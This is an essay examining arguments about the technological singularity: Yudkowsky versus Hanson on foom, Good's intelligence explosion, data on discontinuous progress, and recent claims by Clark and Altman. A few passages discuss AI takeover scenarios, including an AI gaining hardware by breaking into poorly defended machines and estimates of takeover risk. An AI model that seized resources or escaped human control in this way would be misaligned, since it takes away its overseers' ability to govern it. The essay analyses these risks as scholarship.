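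The Skeptic's best argument is that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Skeptic adds that, by David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, hominids would gain by trading with chimpanzees even if chimpanzees were worse at everything. The Believer expects that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution is worth, but can only guess why such a small difference in brains should matter so much. Learning in childhood might compound, or thinking might have a threshold, so that a brain missing one part lacks a whole kind of ability.

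### What the observers could have known

These stories can suggest that a trend fails when the process behind it changes, that such observers would have expected too little, and that they could not have known specifically what would follow. These three conclusions are not equally well supported.

The case for distrusting the trend is strong. In another post from the debate, *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky splits the speed of a search into three factors: how many good improvements are within easy reach, how many resources the search has (such as population size), and how efficiently it turns resources into results. Animal brains became more sophisticated for hundreds of millions of years without changing how evolution itself searched. The Skeptic's long record is therefore almost no evidence of what happens when brains begin to do the designing. Yudkowsky did not object to extending Moore's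 law from 2008 to 2015, since the same sort of people would be doing the same sort of work. He would not say how large the speed-up from faster minds would be, or whether growth would still be exponential.

However, observers can't predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down just from knowing that the process behind it has changed. To expect a speed-up, they would need to know something about what the new process does.

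In the long run, even the Believer among these observers expected too little. The Believer suggests, as the boldest forecast imaginable, that in a billion years brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. Carmakers now design cars with many thousands of parts in less than a decade. Hand axes are less than two million years old, so the forecast was too slow by a factor of at least five hundred.

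In the short run the Skeptic would have looked much better. The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, points out that our ancestors' becoming able to think was followed by "hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis". He blames their cultures, which used the new ability to copy traditions faithfully and suppressed anyone who deviated from them. Whether or not this is the right explanation, an observer who predicted rapid progress in every new millennium would have been wrong nearly every time until quite recently. An observer can underestimate how far progress will eventually go and still greatly overestimate how much will happen soon.

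As for content, imagine an observer who has seen early humans chip axes, tend fires and teach their children.

| Later development | Could the observer have inferred it? |
|---|---|
| Design much faster than natural selection | Yes. People can reject a bad idea without dying of it. |
| Designs that improve over generations | Yes. Children already copy their parents' tools and could add to them. |
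| Writing | Its function, perhaps. The Believer expects humans to invent an accurate store of information, "their equivalent of DNA". Nothing suggests marks on clay. |
| Money | Hardly. It depends on what strangers will accept from one another, and nothing in nature resembles it. |
| Spaceflight | Perhaps that life would spread wherever it could. Not rockets, and not two rival states racing to the Moon. |

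The observer can best predict the general character of the new process and the functions that any such process would need. Particular devices are much harder to predict, and institutions may be hardest of all. A reader of the dialogue illustrated this with two worms discussing the intelligent beings of the future. One fears that these beings will want all the dead leaves and will wriggle much faster. The other trusts that such wise creatures will understand the cycle from leaves to soil to plants and leave it alone. Both worms reason sensibly, but they assume that leaves will be central to the future.

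In Yudkowsky's dialogue, one of the two characters, the Believer, gets the future roughly right by asking how brains work. A crude answer is enough: brains can learn about designs they haven't tried, and language lets them pool what they learn. The dialogue therefore supports distrust of extrapolation more than it supports the unpredictability claim, although people sometimes tell stories like it to show that we cannot know what comes after greater minds. *The First World Takeover* is better evidence for that claim, because its spirit really cannot tell what is coming. But the spirit had never seen a search that built on itself, and people today have seen two, evolution and human thought.

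The Believer's success is fictional. Yudkowsky already knew how human history had turned out when he wrote the lines, and his agents can cite Ricardo even though they have never seen an intelligence. When a reader asked under *Surprised by Brains* how this was not a surface analogy, the answer was, "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." According to another comment there, the main point was to counter "absurdity bias", the habit of rejecting an idea because it sounds absurd. A fairer test would be a real case in which people who extended a trend and people who reasoned about its causes made opposite forecasts. Yudkowsky was interested in how such contests had gone but found it hard to think of one.

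### Hammers and hemlock

Hanson accepted Yudkowsky's account of the origin of life but not his distinction between surface analogies and reasoning about inner causes. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson replied that every way of thinking about a thing keeps some of its features and ignores the rest, and that which features are useful depends on the purpose. A hammer's length and the mass of its head help you work out how hard it hits, while its texture and colour help you judge it as wall art. Comparing a hammer to a mask of similar colour is therefore reasonable if you are decorating a room, but silly if you want to know how hard the hammer is to carry. For the creation of machine minds, Hanson thought the right features were those that economists use to study innovation and growth, and that the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry were relevantly similar events in those terms.

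Yudkowsky answered in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) with two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. You can put him in the class of humans, who have died of it before. Or you can study his biochemistry and conclude that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. The second method works even if nobody has ever drunk hemlock. Yudkowsky also complained that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. Hanson replied that his list of events was not arbitrary, because thousands of researchers had tested these concepts over decades.

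Yudkowsky is right that reasoning from causes, unlike grouping past events, can reach cases without a precedent. But it is only as good as our knowledge of the causes. Biochemists know what coniine does, but when the Believer is asked how a brain can judge a design without testing it, the answer is "You just look at it, dammit!" A reader of the exchange also noted that "optimization process", Yudkowsky's term for both evolution and minds, is a very broad category. Elsewhere in the debate, Yudkowsky admitted that the phenomena are hard to derive from such a theory even in hindsight. For example, he would not say whether the invention of sex should have led to more species or fewer. He tried to use the theory to predict AI only when the question looked easy. That restriction is sensible, but it leaves most questions about life after the singularity unanswered.

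Hanson also objected more specifically to the part about chimpanzees, arguing that they fell behind because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. Among humans, an invention spreads by imitation, so whoever has it first gains only a limited advantage. By this reasoning, humans would share the chimpanzees' fate only if a similar barrier kept the AI systems' innovations from reaching us. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that such a barrier would exist, because a person cannot install a ready-made, improved brain algorithm.

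### The planets with nobody to tell the story

An observer who expects great things of a new process can cite two successes, the first replicator and the human brain. Both examples are subject to a selection effect, because nobody would exist to cite them if either had ended differently. If replicators on a thousand other planets filled their tidal pools and never developed further, no one evolved there to record it.

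*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) studies this effect in a related argument, that human engineers can probably produce human-level intelligence because blind evolution did. The paper compares two hypotheses. On "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level minds, and evolution follows it on most planets with life. On "Hard Intelligence", evolving such minds takes so much luck that it happens on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. On both hypotheses, every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

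Whether our existence still counts as evidence depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then find you are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101, because everyone would be in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred would be if it landed tails.

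Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses with many observers. Before you see your room number, tails is therefore a hundred times more likely than heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

Under self-sampling, the mere fact that humans evolved doesn't help us decide between the hypotheses. Under self-indication, if you start out equally confident in both, Non-hard Intelligence becomes 10^1000 times as likely, because it would produce that many times more planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who reasons this way should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve, even if the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. They grant that drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation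 may seem objectionable, and I expect it will to most people who aren't already committed to self-indication.

Under self-sampling, the useful evidence comes from animals outside our line of descent, because our existence did not require them to be intelligent. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, although our last common ancestor with them, at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. This rules out some ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve, but Shulman lists three remaining possibilities in a set of slides. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from crow or chimpanzee to human may be hard, or the wormlike ancestor may by luck have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, which every later lineage inherited.

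This weakens the conclusion that observers expect too little. If Hard Intelligence is true, a Skeptic who predicts that nothing will come of a planet's animals is right about almost every planet. The dialogue begins after hominids have language, but later steps also had to go well before anyone could write dialogues. The warning about trends still holds, because it depends only on old data being a poor guide to a new process, however rare that process may be.

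### Spectators and builders

People are designing AI, whereas apes did not design us, and this seems to put people in a far better position to forecast the result than any observer of evolution. They know what they want the machines to do, can examine each version before building the next, and have billions of human minds to study for comparison.

Their methods also differ from natural selection in ways that affect how quickly they could succeed. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to simulate the nervous systems of a billion years of evolution within one year. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16. But much of evolution's work had nothing to do with intelligence. For instance, parasites and immune systems evolved against each other, and the same lethal mutations arose again and again. Engineers could avoid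 this waste, though the saving might be a factor of 10^5 or of 10^25. Natural selection also can't build up long-term improvements to its own process because, as Yudkowsky notes, any such improvement dies out unless it also benefits its carriers within a couple of generations. A company can spend years improving its research methods before it sees any return.

Building a system helps less with predicting it than one might hope. Deutsch makes a point like Wolfram's about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think as people do. He argues that nobody can prove what an AGI will never think without running it. Builders can at least run one system before deciding whether to make more, which no ape could do with humans. But the test gives them information about that system, and not necessarily about any others it designs. If it does design others, its builders become more like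 spectators with each generation, and the comparison with evolution fits them better.

### Apes, ants and ladders

Deutsch rejects the analogy's usual assumption that a superhuman mind would stand above us as we stand above apes or insects. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can reproduce the computations of any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything that an AGI can, within limits of speed and memory that technology can remove.

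The discussion thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that computers can help if Rees means we lack speed or memory, as pencil and paper always have. But if Rees means a limit that no such aid could overcome, he is saying that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

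This moves too quickly from computing to understanding. A commenter in the thread could, with an endless notebook and endless time, carry out a calculation step by step without understanding the result. Another recalls that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing why. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) adds that no physical system achieves ideal universality, and that radically augmenting a human would create a different kind of intelligence. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that over a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where they may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked Deutsch whether they could come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thought that, except in cases of brain damage, their hardware didn't prevent it, but that they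 might first have to absorb much of a different culture. He may be right, but if a lifetime is too short for that, the barrier is real for anyone trying to make a forecast.

Even if Deutsch is right, being able to understand an idea does not mean being able to foresee it. Hanson's argument about goldfish has the same limit. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay that draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, argues that nobody can predict unknown explanations from known ones, so detailed forecasts of AI progress are impossible in principle. The premise is plausible for the *content* of new ideas, but it doesn't rule out forecasts of how quickly they will come. It would also apply to human science as much as to superhuman minds.

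In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that intelligence forms a single ladder. They treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There is no neutral way to weigh these goals and environments against one another, so equally plausible formulas could give the same system very different scores. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks, worse than people at others, and liable to make errors that few humans would make, even where it is otherwise brilliant.

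If so, "AI will be to us as we are to animals" has no single meaning, and a forecaster cannot assume that a machine that can do one hard thing will also be able to do what humans find easier. Vinge's comparison of speeds holds up better, because we can compare how long each process takes to solve a given problem without ranking minds overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description also fits the early humans in Yudkowsky's dialogue. They could not match natural selection's best work, since they could not make anything like a living cell. An observer who refused to take them seriously until they could would have missed farming, writing and the Moon landings.

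## The case for a sudden break

An old trend may fail when a new process takes over, but that doesn't tell us whether the new process will begin with a jump. People who expect AI to bring a sudden break need a reason to do with AI itself, and most of them start from one paragraph that Good published in 1965. Chalmers treats it as the basic argument for a singularity. In steps, it runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
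2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine will design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. That machine will design a better one still, and so on.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is reasonable. If the first machine was the best that people could do, a better designer should manage something better. But step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because machines could keep improving forever without improving very much. Suppose the second machine scores ten points higher than the first on some scale, the third adds five points, the fourth two and a half, and so on. Each machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than twenty points ahead of the first. Good's argument for an explosion needs the unstated premise that the ability to design minds grows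 faster than the difficulty of improving them. Chalmers discusses a similar premise, the "proportionality thesis", that a given increase in a designer's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined people educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He thought the hard part was to reach the intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would then cost many times more, and matching a baby Newton only slightly more than that. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

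### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the hidden premise as a question about the size of a number, k. In a nuclear pile, k is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces. For minds, k would be the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, the process dies out. In an example from his debate with Hanson, an optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) speeds itself up by 20%. It uses the time saved to find another 4%, then 0.8%, and the total gain never exceeds 25%.

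How fast a chain reaction grows also depends on how soon the returns arrive. When Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago first sustained a reaction, in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost instantly, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

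Yudkowsky expects an AI to reach the prompt kind of reaction by rewriting its own code or renting more computers instead of waiting for new chip factories. He points out that an investor who can keep reinvesting does far better with a return of 0.1% in an hour than with a hundredfold return in a year. The hourly gains compound to more than 6,000-fold over the year.

None of this shows that k is above 1 for minds. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate when his pile would go critical, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands intelligence that well. His evidence is indirect. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each step towards human intelligence was apparently not much harder than the last. He calls this "incredibly oversimplified" and grants that problems that are hard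 for evolution may not be hard for engineers, and the reverse. He also argues that human minds are poorly designed, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and that we know of no reason why improvement should become much harder just above our level. This is a good reason to expect machines to surpass us, but a weaker reason to expect them to do so suddenly.

### Recursion, insight and spare hardware

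The case for suddenness comes mostly from the 2008 debate, which fills much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was the participants' word for a fast, local increase in one AI's capability. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

Yudkowsky expected a sudden break mainly because of recursion. He thought that once AI does the work of improving AI, progress would outpace curves such as Moore's law. He once asked Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law continued unchanged even after machines became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the designers became smarter. Yudkowsky thought this would require an unexplained coincidence. He concluded that a self-improving mind will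 usually either stall or surge, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

The simplest mathematics doesn't support the claim that only a narrow range of rates produces gradual improvement. A mind that improves in proportion to its ability grows exponentially, whatever the rate. At 3% a year, its ability doubles about every 23 years, which is neither a stall nor a surge. Yudkowsky's better argument is that the pace of human affairs is a tiny part of an enormous range of possible speeds, so a machine is unlikely to improve at that pace by chance. This is persuasive for a machine working alone. But AI research starts at a human pace because humans do it, and it may speed up only as fast as machines take over the work.

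Another reason to expect a sudden break was insight, which MinibearRex (2012), summarising Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, defines as acquiring information that makes many other problems easier. Yudkowsky expected a break when an AI understood the theory of AI as researchers do, well enough to rewrite the textbook. His counterexample was EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built around rules of thumb in the 1980s. Some of its rules could modify other rules, including the ones that did the modifying. EURISKO became champion at a space-war game without having played a human before, but then its improvements stopped leading to new ones. Yudkowsky attributes this to recursion without insight. That may be right, but EURISKO would also have stalled if self-improving programs generally run out of things to improve.

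He also thought that an AI might suddenly acquire far more computing power. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a program might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting it or by breaking into poorly defended machines. Even if ten thousand times the hardware made the AI only ten times better at improving itself, that could be enough to turn slow self-improvement into fast self-improvement. Such a jump requires a large stock of computers that the AI is not already using, so the risk is smaller for a developer that already runs its best system on every chip it can get.

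### Whether one project could keep its lead

A sudden advance could happen across the whole economy or within a single project. Yudkowsky leaned towards the single project. In his most local scenario, AI systems differ so much that they can't exchange improvements, the few leading developers keep their work secret, and one of them finds the algorithm that takes k above 1. A rival seven days behind may then never catch up, depending on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every month, a week's lead makes the leader about 18% more capable, but if it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable.

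Hanson doubted that a small team could get so far by itself. He imagined UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself and plans to emerge only when it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in roughly this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed a key idea, but most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A competitor can pull further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones that others can copy.

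Yudkowsky answered that a computer mouse "isn't recursive enough". He said it might have made its inventor, Douglas Engelbart, 10% better at some kinds of problem, but it doesn't design better mice. Things might have gone differently, he said, if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson found 10% implausibly low for modern office tools, and asked why Yudkowsky applied the word "recursive" only to changes to the mind when so many inventions make further inventions easier. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only the gains that people can reinvest in making better tools. Those gains are the right quantity to argue about, but the 10% was a guess, and neither man had measured them.

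Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* grants that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be new. But it argues that dozens of new factors have come and gone over the last few million years, and growth sped up suddenly and permanently only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains were also spread more equally each time. Yudkowsky calls this sort of argument "reference class tennis", because everyone can choose a different set of past events to compare AI with. However, he moved significantly towards taking seriously a future in which many AI systems advance together, because chess programs had improved faster once their developers began to publish the code.

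### Jumps in the history of technology

Yudkowsky later came to think that ordinary improvement by people may produce large jumps before self-improvement begins. His earlier work left room for this. During the debate he noted that human intelligence had broken with the past even though no hominid could redesign its own brain. In 2013 he allowed that human researchers might set off the process with a basic breakthrough, or by applying "an unprecedented amount of computing power" to methods that scale. If so, there is reason to worry about a jump even before AI systems do AI research. But this version of the case relies less on what is peculiar to AI, and one can check it against how often people's long history of improving machines has produced jumps.

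*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive in one step. Suppose the record on some measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

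AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions of possible jumps and eventually examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It found jumps that delivered more than ten years of progress at once in 20 of the trends, and more than a hundred years in 15. Many of these came from patchy records that made the earlier trend hard to determine. Counting only clear departures from a well-formed trend left ten events that each delivered over a century of progress. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme in their effect. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

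Because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump, their figures are a loose upper limit for technology in general. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts calls the base rate "extremely low" and finds no argument convincing enough to expect a higher rate for AI, though it considers the question open. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won the main competition in 2012.

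However, ten years is a very high bar in a field that moves quickly. If some ability doubles every six months, a thousandfold improvement overnight is only five years of progress, and AI Impacts would not have counted it. The number of years measures how surprising a jump is compared with the old trend, and a less surprising jump can still be dangerous.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes several jumps that happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Early aeroplanes became faster and flew further every year, but they could not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. Two pilots did so in 1919, at about four times the speed of the best liners. Nuclear weapons also had a threshold, because they need a critical mass. Other jumps had less to do with what was technically possible. The German army's Paris Gun of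 the First World War fired shells about 25 miles high, against a previous record of around one mile, and Grace suspects that nobody had earlier thought such a gun worth building. So people can produce very large jumps without self-improving machines, though they seldom do. None of the ten cases shows what happens when a technology does its own research.

### A break or a steep trend

The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend fitted to the Royal Navy's largest ships. But those ships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Builders then took about forty years to exceed the *Great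 Eastern*.

To tell a break from a steep trend, people would have to choose a measure in advance and take readings often. If doubling times have been shrinking, a new reading close to the accelerating curve is part of the trend. It is a break only if it lies far above that curve and more frequent tests find no systems of intermediate ability. It also helps to look for thresholds, because steady progress can produce a break when it crosses one. Rockets improved steadily in the 1950s, but a ballistic missile can't cross an ocean without travelling far faster than any aeroplane. Someone watching rockets improve could therefore have predicted a sudden jump in the speed of delivering weapons across the Atlantic.

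People outside an AI company see only its occasional releases, so gradual progress can look like a jump to them. Even with a complete record, it may be hard to tell early on whether progress will level off. Suppose human researchers contribute one improvement in every round of work, and each improvement lets AI systems make k more in the next round. By the tenth round, the total is 9.6 improvements a round if k is 0.99 and 10.5 if k is 1.01. By the thousandth, the first process has levelled off at 100 a round and the second has passed two million. In the tenth round, the human researchers could find out which process they were in by pausing their work. The number of improvements would then fall by 1% a round in the first process and rise by 1% a round in the second.

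## The case for a gradual singularity

People who think the singularity is gradual can accept Good's feedback loop, in which machines design better machines. They believe the loop is already running, with humans still doing part of the work, and that it speeds up as machines take over more of that work. If so, nobody will be able to name the day it began, as with the Industrial Revolution.

### Clark's lecture and Altman's essay

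Clark co-founded Anthropic and, according to Wisdom of Crowds, heads the Anthropic Institute. In Bangkok, he described the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and argued that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that this has begun. Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. In mathematics, people have used AI systems to propose solutions to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem (a question about the equations of fluid flow), the Jacobian conjecture and several problems that Paul Erdős left open, and in many cases the core insights came from the AI. Researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs developed largely by AI are already in trials. AI systems can increasingly run laboratory equipment remotely. Clark was most struck that the same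 technology underlies all of these examples.

Mathematics is Clark's best example, partly because a computer can check a formal proof as soon as someone writes it, which is unusual in science. A drug has to go through years of trials, however quickly AI designed it. Test scores are weaker evidence still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics for less than three dollars each. The physicists behind the test cautioned that such success had not yet led to advances in their field by AI agents. Clark therefore has strong evidence that AI does frontier research in at least one science, but his definition requires science as a whole to be speeding up, which is still mostly a prediction.

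Clark told his audience that the world, which has about ten million researchers, might one day have a billion virtual ones, according to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile of him. He also cited an Anthropic economic model in which annual US output rises from just over $30 trillion now to $44 trillion by 2030. He admitted that this "sounds very outlandish", according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). It is the most extreme of three scenarios. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026) gives the other two as $36.3 trillion and $34.1 trillion, compared with $33.5 trillion without any extra push from AI, so the most modest scenario is hardly a singularity. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, about 80% of each group thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like that of 2026, as EconoTimes' *Clark Says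 AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) notes.

Sixteen months before Clark's lecture, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and that so far it was much less weird than one would expect. He was proud of another line in the essay, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims "ChatGPT is already more powerful"*: "From a relativistic perspective, the singularity happens bit by bit". Presumably he meant that people judge each year's change from the point they have already reached, so no single year feels like a break. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* summarises his mechanism as a set of loops running at once, in which AI improves research, research yields better AI and better robots, and the robots build the infrastructure for more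 powerful AI.

Both men profit if investors believe them. Clark's fortune had reached $15.5 billion by September 2026. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compares many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches", and takes his essay's thesis to be that AI is all upside. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an independent newsletter about AI, objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to reassure readers when the default outcome is very clearly not fine. These are good reasons to doubt that the change will be gentle, but they don't count against the claim that it is gradual, since a gradual process can still end very badly.

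### Points of no return

Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took Altman's "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can get back out. The image suits a gradual singularity because someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon. Taken literally, though, it implies that by June 2025 people could no longer turn back, which is a far bolder claim than saying that AI had begun to help with AI research.

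In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, "is not technically one singular moment" because it has no exact start time. He still finds it useful to say that it has clearly begun once humans are less and less involved and each advance brings the next one sooner. He thinks humans will probably lose the ability to change course gradually too, but that there can be a point of no return, after which their decisions no longer make any practical difference to the outcome. He distinguishes this point from the arrival of any particular AI system and from the day when AIs are visibly in charge.

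A boat drifting towards a waterfall is in a similar position. The current speeds up smoothly, so the danger does not begin at any one moment. But there is a point of no return, which depends on both the current and how fast the crew can row. If they can row at five kilometres an hour, they cannot get back once the current is faster than that, and the water may still look calm when they reach this point.

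For AI, the equivalent of rowing speed is how quickly companies and governments can act. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he thinks AI companies would need at least months, and possibly six to twelve, to secure their systems against theft. A company that needs twelve months has to start twelve months before the danger arrives, and there may be no visible sign when that deadline comes.

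Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The term comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028. He therefore rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that would fail if events took longer.

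### Kurzweil's curve and Hanson's steps

The idea of a gradual singularity is much older than these announcements. Kurzweil helped popularise it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where, according to Fortune (2026), he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. That sixteen-year gap sets him apart from Yudkowsky, who thought the whole ascent might take weeks or hours. Kurzweil treats human-level AI as one more point on the existing curve of progress. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, it would grow about 65,000-fold over those sixteen years without the doubling ever speeding up. Yudkowsky's objection that progress should outrun the old curve once machines do the designing applies to this same period.

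*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) compares how well different curves fit 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The estimates are based largely on population, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence for most of that time. A hyperbola, the kind of curve that von Foerster had fitted to population, missed the data by 10% on average, while a sum of four exponentials missed by only 1.8%. The comparison somewhat favors the exponentials, because four of them have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

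Hanson preferred a version with three exponentials and an adjustable transition between them. If x is the output of the old way of growing and y that of the new, total output is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. When a is large, total output is close to whichever of x and y is bigger, so the economy switches sharply from one to the other. When a is close to zero, the old and new ways support each other and the change is slow. The best fit had these modes:

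| Mode | Came to dominate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |

The parameter *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes sense because hunters and farmers competed for the same land. It was 0.094 for the change to industry, which was so slow that Hanson's model had it only half finished around 2020. This is why the economy he observed was doubling about every fifteen years rather than every six.

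Each mode grew about 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. For the first comparison, Hanson used the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. If the next mode speeds up by a similar factor, world output will double every one to two and a half weeks. In Hanson's example, the new mode starts to have a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

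The same method gives much looser results when Hanson uses the sum of four exponentials, where the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. His dates are worse, running from 1963 to 2162 depending on the assumptions, and some had already passed when he wrote. He tested the models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The sum of exponentials then predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold because it put the transition to industry forty years too late. Hanson concluded that the growth rates were more reliable than the dates. In the abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, doubling in days. The inference is weak because it rests on three transitions,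 one of which is from brains to economies.

By 2008, Hanson expected growth to become 60 to 250 times faster, with the economy doubling every week to every month (quoted in Econlib, 2008). Dividing fifteen years by 250 gives about three weeks, so the one-week figure seems to be based on the six-year doubling time in his earlier model.

Hanson's history supports only part of the gradual view. It suggests that a great acceleration can spread through a whole economy over years, without any one project racing ahead. But Hanson describes growth that jumps from one rate to another, unlike Kurzweil's smooth curve. In a 2016 Fox Business interview, *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests*, he described steady growth within each age, then a sudden transition to growth at least fifty times faster. Each transition took no longer than the economy had previously taken to double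 in size, which for an industrial economy is about fifteen years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he called the next transition a "discontinuity".

### What "slow" means

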